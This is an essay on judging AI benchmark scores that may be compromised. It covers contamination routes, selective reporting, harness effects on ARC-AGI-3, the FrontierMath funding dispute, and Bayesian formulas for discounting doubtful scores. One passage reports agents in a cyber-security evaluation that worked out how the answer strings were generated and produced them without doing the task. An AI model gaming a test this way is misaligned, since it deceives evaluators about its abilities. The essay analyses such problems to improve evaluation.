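# How much to believe an AI benchmark score when the benchmark may not be independent

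## What makes a benchmark score independent evidence?

An AI benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, track a model's progress during training and advertise it on release. Regulators have also begun to use them, for example to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarking, adopts a definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics that researchers take to represent some wider task or capability.

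That last step is an inference, and it can fail. If a model solves 80 of 100 algebra problems, we know that it can produce right answers to those 80. People usually care about whether it would do as well on 100 new algebra problems, which is a further claim. A model's capability is what it can do on new tasks of a given kind, and its score on one set of those tasks is only evidence of that capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that people who see a high score on a mathematics benchmark tend to credit the model with mathematical reasoning in general.

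Psychologists faced the same problem long ago with personality tests, because nobody can observe personality directly. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend it to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the term to language models. A test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of the capability or because something irrelevant to the capability influences the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also takes this distinction from the theory of testing. The concern here is irrelevant influence, especially from a developer's access to the test. A score is compromised if something other than the capability raised it, and the inflation is how many points higher it is than what the model would score on equally hard questions it had never seen.

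### Weighing evidence with odds

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a possible compromise should matter. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. For example, a woman wakes up and wonders whether it rained overnight. It rains in her town one night in five, so before she looks outside she gives rain a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. This is her prior, the probability she gives to a claim before she counts the new evidence.

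She looks out and sees a wet lawn. After a rainy night the lawn is wet on 90% of mornings. After a dry night dew makes it wet on 10%. The wet lawn is therefore nine times as probable if it rained as if it did not, and that number, nine, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds go from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 4, which is a probability of about 69%.

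Now suppose her neighbour has a sprinkler that reaches the lawn and runs on half of all nights, whatever the weather. The lawn is now wet after 95% of rainy nights and 55% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to about 1.7, so the same wet grass raises her probability of rain from 20% to only about 30%. She has not seen the sprinkler run, and it may not have, but the wet grass is much weaker evidence of rain because it easily could have.

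A high benchmark score is stronger evidence of a capability when a model without that capability would be unlikely to achieve it. Every other way of getting a high score makes that more likely, which weakens the evidence. A benchmark is independent if the developer could not have raised the score through access to the test or influence over it.

### Who paid, and what could have produced the score

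In ordinary speech, "independent" also has an organisational meaning, which concerns who paid for the benchmark, who owns the questions and who ran the test. Evidential independence, as just described, means that nothing except ability could easily have produced the score. Organisational facts are easier to find out, so disputes tend to start with them, as the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath did. Funding does not raise a score by itself, but it matters because it may come with something that can, such as a copy of the questions.

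The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, has organisational ties to the AI laboratories that donate to it. It announced that five laboratories were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series. Under its published testing policy, sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden questions, staff with a stake in a laboratory stay out of decisions about it, and a panel of academics reviews the method. These are the foundation's own statements, but they are relevant because they concern whether a donor could get access to the test. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, ARC Prize has to send the questions there. It requires the developer to agree not to retain them, but acknowledges that some may still leak and therefore calls the set "Semi-Private".

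SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, shows that scores can become doubtful without any payment changing hands, even when a competitor built the test. OpenAI assembled the benchmark's 500 software-repair tasks in 2024 from problems in public code repositories, and Anthropic and Google reported scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one of the reference solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the fix down to the line numbers. OpenAI has an interest in how its rivals look, and it published examples rather than a count of affected tasks. But it also listed its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models, and readers can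 see the transcripts.

### The routes to a compromised score

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in what a model trained on or can look up. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts it into five kinds, according to the safeguard each gets past: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. The paper's main claim is that the best-known safeguard, a private set of questions that the developer never sees, prevents only the direct kind. On most items, two outside coders who applied the scheme to 29 documents agreed only a little more than chance would predict, partly because the documents disclosed so little. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist than as a measuring instrument.

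The clearest way for a benchmark score to lose its independence is for the model to train on the exact questions. Given a SWE-bench task's number and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the reference fix, including the new condition that the human programmer had added. Eriksson and colleagues relate an older example, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found in 2023 that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted on the programming-contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data for such direct contamination, but keeping the questions secret prevents it.

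Paraphrases are harder to filter out. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) deliberately trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. They then tested it on paraphrases of those questions, and its accuracy was 97%, against 25% for a copy trained without the leaked questions. A developer who searches the training data for runs of words identical to the test will miss such paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues still count them as direct contamination, because there would have been nothing to paraphrase if the benchmark's makers had kept the questions private.

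Keeping a benchmark secret isn't enough if the model can learn the answers elsewhere. Suppose a hospital writes a private test from published case reports. Even if the test never leaks, a model that has read the reports online can recall the diagnoses. This is called derivative contamination, and it probably affects SWE-bench too. In its written reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 recalled the release notes of Django, a web framework, and used them to supply a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. It could have read those notes without seeing the benchmark. Checking where the questions came from helps against derivative contamination, but not against temporal contamination, in which the answer became public after the source material did. For example, a model asked to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease may have already read about the discovery.

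A developer can also make practice data that imitates the test without containing any of its questions or answers. Chai and colleagues measured something close to this when they trained models on part of a benchmark and tested them on other questions from it. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 86%, compared with 27% for a copy without that training. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, where accuracy was 48% compared with 41%. Writing new questions doesn't remove this distributional contamination if they follow the old pattern. Angulo and colleagues propose checking for it by renaming the people in a problem, changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant clause, and seeing whether the score falls.

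It is debatable whether practice of this kind compromises a score, since people also learn by practicing. The answer depends on how broad a claim the score has to support. The 86% is evidence that the model can answer questions in the style of TruthfulQA, which the practice taught it to do, but it may be very weak evidence that the model resists misconceptions in general.

Models that can use tools can also find the answers during the test, either in the test environment, for instance in the version history of the code that the model has to repair, or on the open web. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber-security evaluation in which a model completed a task by producing a secret string. According to Angulo and colleagues, who draw on the company's report and on an independent investigation, the agents worked out within hours how the benchmark generates those strings, and could produce one for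 any task without doing the task. It is not known whether this changed any reported score. No safeguard against contamination in training, including the use of fresh questions, prevents contamination acquired during the test. The makers of a benchmark cannot vouch for later runs by other people, so whoever runs the test has to cut off the network, read the transcripts and monitor the boundary of the test environment.

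The remaining routes involve selection. The five kinds do not cover them because no answer reaches the model. A developer may build many versions of a model and publish the one that did best on the test. This can happen even on Chatbot Arena, a site with no answer key, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few favoured companies could try many variants there in private and keep only the top one. In a simulation of variants with an average rating of 1,200, privately testing 20 of them raised the best rating by about 50 points compared with no private testing. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, described a cruder method used for Llama 4. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the *Financial Times*, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.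 He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was not inclined to be generous, but if he is right, no single model achieved all the published scores.

Selection can also happen among repeated runs of a single model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a mild example. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's flagship model at six levels of reasoning effort with the same supporting software, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The figure that made the news was 99.9%, from the "high" setting. The top setting, "max", scored 98.6%, so about a point of the headline figure may be luck. ARC Prize published all six scores, so readers can see this for themselves. If a developer ran a test privately and announced only the top score, readers wouldn't know how many attempts it took. Keeping the questions hidden doesn't prevent either form of selection. A rule set beforehand about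 which version and which runs will count does help, as does at least an honest count of the attempts.

### When only the harness changes

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported a second ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra, 62.7%, alongside the 99.9%. The gap is far wider than luck could explain. Both scores come from the Semi-Private questions, but the harness differed, meaning the software, tools and computing budget with which a tester runs a model.

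ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. These features matter a great deal because the player has to remember what it has tried. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it did without the adapter at maximum effort.

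OpenAI had reported the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Changing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, using games anyone could practise on, but ARC Prize's later runs make its account much more credible because ARC Prize controlled them and used hidden games.

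None of this means the 99.9% score is compromised. Memory doesn't give a model the answers, and nothing suggests that the adapter gave Astra information about the hidden games. Astra's 62.7% measures how the model does with a minimal interface common to all developers, while its 99.9% measures how it does with the memory its developer built for it. It is a mistake to mix scores from the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the site had also printed, and found that the two numbers came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gap.

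A harness can still compromise a score if its builders use knowledge of the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in trials with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness in effect contained part of the solution. The question is therefore whether a harness would help as much on games its builders had never seen. As far as anyone can tell, Astra's adapter would, since its features are general and OpenAI says it uses them in its ordinary products.

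## What happened when OpenAI reported o3's score on FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, launched it in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. Epoch said in its launch announcement, quoted in Manifold's *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, that it had tested six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that current systems solved less than 2% of the problems. It also attributed scores above 90% on older mathematics tests partly to contamination. FrontierMath was supposed to avoid this because, as Fortune (2025) reported, it contained only "new and unpublished" problems.

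On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said that it had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's chart put the previous best at 2.0%. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reprinted. Those settings let o3 do a great deal of computing on each problem. The models that Epoch tested for the launch had 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for thinking. The two scores therefore came from different test setups, and the jump from 2% to 25% probably exaggerates the difference between the models.

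On the same day, Epoch released a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, with a new footnote that The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. The footnote did not specify what the support was or whether OpenAI had seen the problems.

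### What OpenAI owned and could see

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the discussion forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known who was paying for the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had many of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 launch.

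Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark, and it owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would own those 50 too, but would receive only their wording. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else.

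Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The agreement did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch conceded that many of them had not known.

OpenAI got the 25% score by running the test itself, on problems whose answers it had, with a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. Its rivals did not have the answers, so a comparison between o3 and their models was uneven even if OpenAI never exploited its access.

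### What people said in the score's defence

Several people gave reasons to think that the score was not compromised. The one that attracted the most attention came from Besiroglu, who wrote a month after OpenAI announced the score that Epoch had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". The agreement did not cover any other use of the materials.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally thought the score was "legit", meaning that OpenAI had not trained on the problems. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes him as adding that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch itself could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 independently.

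That test depended on the held-out set, and Epoch's accounts of the set did not agree. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI supported "our decision to maintain a separate, unseen holdout set", which readers naturally took to mean that the set existed. On 19 January the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce corrected his summary of the affair to say that, according to Glazer, Epoch was still building the set.

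Glazer also said that OpenAI would have no prior exposure to the held-out problems, and that Epoch would choose them at random from a larger batch it was producing in the same way as before. "This will be airtight," he wrote. Random selection makes it less likely that the held-out problems are harder or easier than the rest of the batch. The promise of no prior exposure seems to conflict with Epoch's later statement that OpenAI would get the wording of those problems, unless Epoch meant to test o3 before handing them over. The wording matters because a company can hire people to work out the answers from it.

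Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave the most detailed assurance. In the statement that bruce reproduces, he said that FrontierMath had not guided the development of o3, or of its predecessor o1, at all. He said OpenAI had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on any data aimed at the benchmark. He said he was extremely confident of this because OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after picking the version to announce.

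If this is accurate, it rules out much more than the verbal promise does. It rules out training on paraphrases or imitations of the problems as well as the originals, and choosing among versions of o3 by their FrontierMath scores. It leaves open how many runs or settings OpenAI tried with the chosen version before reporting 25.2%. It also applies only to the December 2024 version of o3, and outsiders could not check the dates.

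### How readers disagreed

Many commenters on LessWrong thought that OpenAI probably had not trained on the answers. A mathematician who had contributed problems considered it unlikely and against the company's interests. Others reasoned that a hard test is more useful to a developer if its models have not memorised it, since the developer can then use it to tell whether the next model is better. The timing also supported this view. According to Scientific American, Epoch had hired Glazer for the new project only in September 2024, which left little time for the problems to influence a model that OpenAI announced in December.

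Critics of the verbal promise replied that a developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to develop its models. It could run the test on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. It could also use the written solutions to check a second model that grades the steps of the first model's reasoning. One defender asked what OpenAI would gain by this, since it could set aside its own problems for the same purpose or hire mathematicians to write some. That is a fair point about the company's motives, but changes chosen this way may suit FrontierMath in particular as well as making a model better at mathematics, and to the extent that they do, they would inflate the score. Unlike the verbal promise, McAleese's later statement does address this objection, at least for the model that OpenAI announced in December.

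Some readers wanted the promise in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. Another contributor to the benchmark doubted that a document would be very reassuring, asking how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept to it and saying that developers often train on test data without noticing. The reply was that a binding commitment would at least create a legal risk if a whistleblower came forward, and that OpenAI's willingness to sign would be mildly informative. A written promise would therefore have helped deter deliberate cheating but done very little to prevent accidental training on the test data.

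They also disagreed about whether the secrecy was relevant to the score. Some thought that because OpenAI had concealed its funding, its other claims about the benchmark deserved less trust. One reader believed the o3 result was probably legitimate, because faking progress would be a very bad move for a company that could make real progress, but then noticed that concealing the funding had also been a bad move. The reader's argument depends on OpenAI reliably recognizing its own interests.

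Some readers were also angry that mathematicians who worried about the dangers of AI had unknowingly helped OpenAI build stronger models. That complaint would stand even if the 25% score were entirely genuine.

### The bet on the held-out problems

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, someone opened a market, *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset*, on whether the held-out test would confirm OpenAI's figure. One saved copy of the page gives the chance of YES as 59%, and another gives 72%. The 59% copy shows slightly more play money traded, so the chance had presumably fallen from 72% to 59%.

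The market was to resolve YES if o3 scored between 20% and 30% on the held-out set, and NO if it scored outside that range, if OpenAI declined the test, or if nobody had completed the test by 31 December 2024 (evidently a slip for 2025). Both copies date from before the market resolved. In March 2025 a FrontierMath contributor remarked that results for the held-out set did not seem to be public. If o3's result was still not public at the end of the year, the market should have resolved NO under its rules, even though nobody would have learned anything about contamination.

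The rules mixed the question of whether OpenAI's score was honest with several others, so the price can't be read as the probability that it was. A refusal or a delay counted as NO, and so did a score above 30%, which would hardly suggest cheating. One trader pointed out that making two sets of such problems equally hard is difficult, and that this alone could easily account for a five-point difference.

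Chance matters too, because 50 problems is a small sample. Suppose o3 could solve 25% of new problems and the held-out set was exactly as hard as the rest. For a YES, o3 would need between 10 and 15 right answers. If we treat the problems as independent, the binomial probability of this is about 67%. Someone certain that the score was honest and that the test would take place should therefore have given YES the same probability, which lies between the two recorded prices.

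Now suppose that five of the 25 points were inflation, so that o3 could solve only 20% of new problems. The probability of a YES would still be about 53%. The likelihood ratio is 0.67 / 0.53, or about 1.3, so a YES would have been only weak evidence against a slight inflation. The test would have been much better at detecting a large inflation, because if o3 could solve only 10% of new problems, the probability of a YES would have been about 2%.

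### Why Epoch's own runs scored lower

Meanwhile, Epoch had begun testing OpenAI's models on the main set of problems, and its scores were far below OpenAI's. The gap appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released before o3. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a tool for running Python code, solved over 32% of the problems at the first attempt. Epoch's score for o3-mini at high effort was 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, compares the two scores. OpenAI also reported more than 28% on the hardest of the three difficulty tiers, nearly as high as its overall score, while Epoch, running o3-mini at medium effort, found that the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

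OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 with a model card that gave no FrontierMath score, as a trader noted on Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?*. On 18 April, Epoch published its own score for o3, which was about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* contrasted this with the 25% that OpenAI had claimed in December.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's score for o3 may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's runs covered 180 problems from a November 2024 version of the benchmark, while Epoch's covered 290 from a February 2025 version.

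The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap for o3. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 right answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, o3 would have solved only 16% of the 180. Epoch's 290 leave out ten problems that it has made public. If those ten were also among the 180 and o3 solved them all, its score would rise only to about 22%.

The model had changed as well. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI had a reason to prefer this explanation, but it has outside support. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation found the released o3 significantly worse than the December preview on the foundation's own puzzles.

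The computing budget probably mattered a great deal. In a comment on the essay about over-updating, Glazer said that OpenAI's results came from far longer reasoning than ordinary users could get, and that the model was often good at using the extra time to catch its own mistakes. TechCrunch noticed that OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower-bound score close to the one Epoch later found, so the 25% was the top of a range from the start. In November 2025 Epoch raised its token budget tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because newer models kept running out, so the earlier limit may have lowered some models' scores.

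The gap is harder to explain by contamination. OpenAI had the answers to most of the problems in Epoch's runs. A model that had memorised those answers should have produced many of them for Epoch too, since recalling an answer takes little computing. The 10% score is therefore some evidence against wholesale memorisation, though only weak evidence about the December model, which was a different version. It has little bearing on subtler ways that access to the problems could have raised the score, such as choosing a harness because it did well on them.

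There is also some direct evidence of how o3-mini reached its answers. OpenAI gave Epoch the raw reasoning from 29 attempts by o3-mini at high effort, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) reports how 14 mathematicians assessed this reasoning. They found extreme erudition but "not just memorization". The model could often find the right theorems even when the problem's writer had deliberately hidden which ones were needed. In a substantial minority of the correct attempts, it partly guessed, for example by spotting a pattern and using it without trying to prove it. OpenAI did not provide all the reasoning or the code for the runs, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it got the answer. Still, it would be odd for a model that had simply memorised the answers to work like this.

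These gaps would also have affected the bet on Manifold. Suppose Epoch had run the released o3 on the held-out problems with its own harness and it had scored 10%. The market would have resolved NO, even though o3 had also scored 10% on problems whose answers OpenAI had. To isolate the effect of contamination, Epoch would have needed to run the same model with the same harness on both sets.

Even if the 25% score was honest, it was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than people first thought. Glazer told the essayist that, given the score, he expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. But as far as the essayist knew, o3-mini, which had a higher reported score, could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. It also did worse on high-school competition problems than the essayist had at about 15. He tried it only through the ordinary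 chat interface, with less computing power than OpenAI used. His main explanation was that FrontierMath problems require a number or expression that a program can check, whereas Olympiad problems require proofs, and problems with numerical answers often take more calculation than invention.

### The benchmark's later history

The benchmark's problems also contained many mistakes. In March 2025, four months after Epoch published the first of the public example problems, the same author reported that it made no sense as written. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that a formula was wrong, and Epoch corrected it. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two problems of Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally hard problems it added in 2025, and adjusted several models' scores.

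On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the whole benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. In the first three tiers, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so such errors tend to lower the scores of able models. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% both come from the uncorrected problems, so neither is directly comparable with a score on the second version.

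Epoch AI still states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but it set different terms for a newer benchmark of problems that no mathematician has solved. That benchmark has no solutions to leak, but a developer could still gain an advantage from the programs that check proposed solutions. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch offers access to those programs for a fee and commits to granting it uniformly, with no exclusive access.

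## How far should a doubtful score move the estimate?

Many people who followed the FrontierMath dispute thought OpenAI's score was probably honest but were not certain. Someone in that position can estimate the probability that the score is honest, then use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should count.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company announces that its new model solved 60% of the problems in a difficult chemistry benchmark. The company paid for the benchmark and has a copy of the problems. An evaluator wants to know whether the model is capable, meaning that it would solve at least half of a set of new chemistry problems of the same kind and difficulty. Before the announcement, she put the probability of this at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

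### Deriving the update

We will call a score of 60% or more a high score, and a test clean if only ability and luck affect the score. Besides her prior, the evaluator needs four numbers:

- a1 is the probability that a capable model gets a high score on a clean test. Here it is 0.5, because a model that can solve half of such problems often can't solve 60% of them.
- a0 is the probability that an incapable model gets a high score on a clean test. Here it is 0.01, since the model would have to be lucky.
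- b is the probability of a high score if the benchmark is compromised. Here it is 0.8, and for now we assume it is the same for capable and incapable models.
- q is the probability that the benchmark is compromised for this model. The evaluator has to choose it before she sees the score.

A capable model can get a high score in two ways. The test may be clean and the model may do well on it, which has a probability of (1 − q)a1. Or the benchmark may be compromised and produce a high score, which has a probability of qb. These can't both happen, so we add them. The same reasoning gives an incapable model a probability of (1 − q)a0 + qb. Dividing one sum by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

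likelihood ratio = ((1 − q)a1 + qb) / ((1 − q)a0 + qb)

Suppose the evaluator sets q at 20%. A capable model then gets a high score with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, and an incapable one with a probability of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.168. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3. Her odds go from 1 to 19 up to 3.3 to 19, which is a probability of about 15%. Other values of q give these results:

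| q | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 72% |
| 1% | 28 | 60% |
| 5% | 10.4 | 35% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 15% |

Even a small doubt makes a high score much weaker evidence. At q = 5%, the evaluator is 95% sure that the test is clean, but the score is only about a fifth as strong as it would be if she were certain. This is because an incapable model has only about a 1% chance of getting a high score by luck on a clean test, and the possibility of a compromise adds another 4 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the likelihood ratio falls by about half once q reaches a0/b, which is 1.25% in this example.

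Imagine 10,000 announcements like this one, with q at 20%. In 500 of them the model is capable. Of those 500 models, 400 take a clean test and 200 of these score high, while the other 100 take a compromised test and 80 score high. Of the 9,500 incapable models, 7,600 take a clean test and 76 of these score high, while the other 1,900 take a compromised test and 1,520 score high. That makes 1,876 high scores, of which 280, or 15%, belong to capable models.

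Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, derived an equivalent formula for scientific instruments that may not work. They assume that a reliable instrument always reports correctly whether a predicted consequence of a hypothesis holds, and that an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability whether or not the consequence holds. In their numerical example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the predicted consequence has a probability of 75% if the hypothesis is true and 25% if it is false. A positive report from an instrument known to be reliable would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 75%. If the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports half the time, the same report raises it to only 62.5%.

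Taking a score at face value means setting q to zero in the formula, which assumes that no compromise is possible. Ignoring the score means using a likelihood ratio of 1. But the numerator exceeds the denominator by (1 − q)(a1 − a0), so the ratio is above 1 unless the evaluator is certain of a compromise or thinks that capable models do no better than incapable ones on a clean test. At q = 50%, for example, the likelihood ratio is 1.6 and the probability of capability rises from 5% to about 8%, which may be too small a change to affect any decision.

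### Why a harder test doesn't remove the doubt

People sometimes cite a test's difficulty to defend a doubtful score, and it is a good reason to think that a0 is very small. A FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days, so no model will get a quarter of them right by luck. But difficulty is no reason to think that q is small, and the likelihood ratio has a limit however small a0 is.

To see this, let a0 fall to zero. The bottom of the fraction falls with it, but no lower than qb. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed

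((1 − q)a1 + qb) / qb = 1 + (1 − q)a1 / (qb)

With q at 20%, this ceiling is 1 + 0.4 / 0.16 = 3.5. The evaluator's likelihood ratio was already 3.3, so a harder test can barely raise it. Suppose the benchmark's makers reduce the chance of a lucky high score from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the test were certainly clean, the likelihood ratio would rise from 50 to 500, and the probability that the model has the capability would rise from 72% to 96%. With q at 20%, that probability rises only from 14.9% to 15.5%, and it would reach only 15.6% if a lucky high score were impossible.

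In practice a harder test may be worse, because capable models also do worse on it. If a1 drops from 0.5 to 0.2 while b stays the same, the ceiling falls from 3.5 to 2. And b may well stay the same, since a model that has memorised an answer can produce it however hard the problem is. Making the test easier for capable models helps only up to a point. Even if every capable model got a high score on a clean test, the ceiling would be 6, and the evaluator would end up at 24%.

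DNA evidence has the same limit. Suppose only one person in a billion shares the DNA profile found at a crime scene, but the laboratory reports a false match in one of every 1,000 tests of people who don't share it. A reported match is then only about 1,000 times more likely if the suspect left the DNA than if he didn't. A test that could distinguish one person in a trillion would be hardly any better, because almost all false matches come from laboratory mistakes.

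Reducing the doubt is much more effective. If the evaluator learns something that halves q to 10%, the ceiling rises from 3.5 to 6.6, and at q = 1% it is about 63. A moderately hard benchmark that the developer has never seen can therefore give stronger evidence than an extremely hard one whose answers the developer has.

The ceiling limits how far the score can move the evaluator's belief, but her final estimate also depends on her initial one. A colleague who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was capable would move to 77% on the same evidence.

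### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumed that the probability of a compromise does not depend on whether the model is capable. Bovens and Hartmann make the same assumption about their instruments and consider it plausible only as long as one's reasons for trusting the instrument have nothing to do with whether the hypothesis is true. In the case of a benchmark they might. A company with a weak model has more to gain from a compromised score than a company whose model would do well anyway. We can allow for this by using q1 for the probability of a compromise if the model is capable and q0 for the probability if it is not:

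likelihood ratio = ((1 − q1)a1 + q1b) / ((1 − q0)a0 + q0b)

The evaluator's answer depends much more on q0 than on q1. If companies with capable models never compromise a test, so that q1 is zero, and q0 stays at 20%, the answer falls only from 15% to 14%. It rises only to 16% if q1 is 40% and q0 is still 20%, as one could argue is more realistic because the companies with the best models can most easily afford to commission benchmarks. But if q1 is 20% and q0 is 40%, the answer drops to 8%. Capable models often get high scores whether or not the test is compromised, whereas nearly all the high scores of incapable models come from compromised tests.

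The evaluator should therefore set q to her estimate of how likely a compromise would be if the model lacked the capability. If she thinks weak developers are under great pressure to produce a good score, her q should be higher than her estimate for developers in general. If q1 is zero and q0 exceeds about 62%, a high score even counts as evidence against the capability, because incapable models would then be more likely than capable ones to get it. That would require a remarkably dishonest or careless industry, and the argument about incentives is a conjecture about developers' behavior that isn't based on any measurement.

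The value of b is also open to question. A figure of 0.8 may be reasonable if the model has trained on the answer key, but most of the other routes are weaker. A company that tries a few versions of a model and publishes the best one may gain only a few points, which would rarely be enough to take an incapable model to 60%. If b is 0.2 and q is 20%, the likelihood ratio is 9.2 and the probability of capability is 33%. The table gives a similar figure, 35%, for q = 5% and b = 0.8, because qb is 0.04 in both cases. The evidence weakens as the probability rises that a compromise both happened and was large enough to produce the score. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that a minor compromise happened and still learn a good deal from a very high score.

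Finally, b may depend on ability. *Formal Models of Inference* explains that Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable instrument as a randomizer, whose reports are independent of the state of nature. That description fits a model that recites a leaked answer key, but it fits less well if the model has seen only hints or similar problems, which a capable model can probably use better than an incapable one. If a capable model gets a high score on a compromised test with probability 0.9, an incapable one does so with probability 0.3, and q is 20%, the likelihood ratio is 8.5 and the evaluator's answer is 31%.

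All these variations put her estimate between 8% and 33%, compared with 5% before the announcement and 72% if she had taken the score at face value. The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain, and a more complicated formula won't narrow it unless she has evidence for its inputs.

### When the score is only partly inflated

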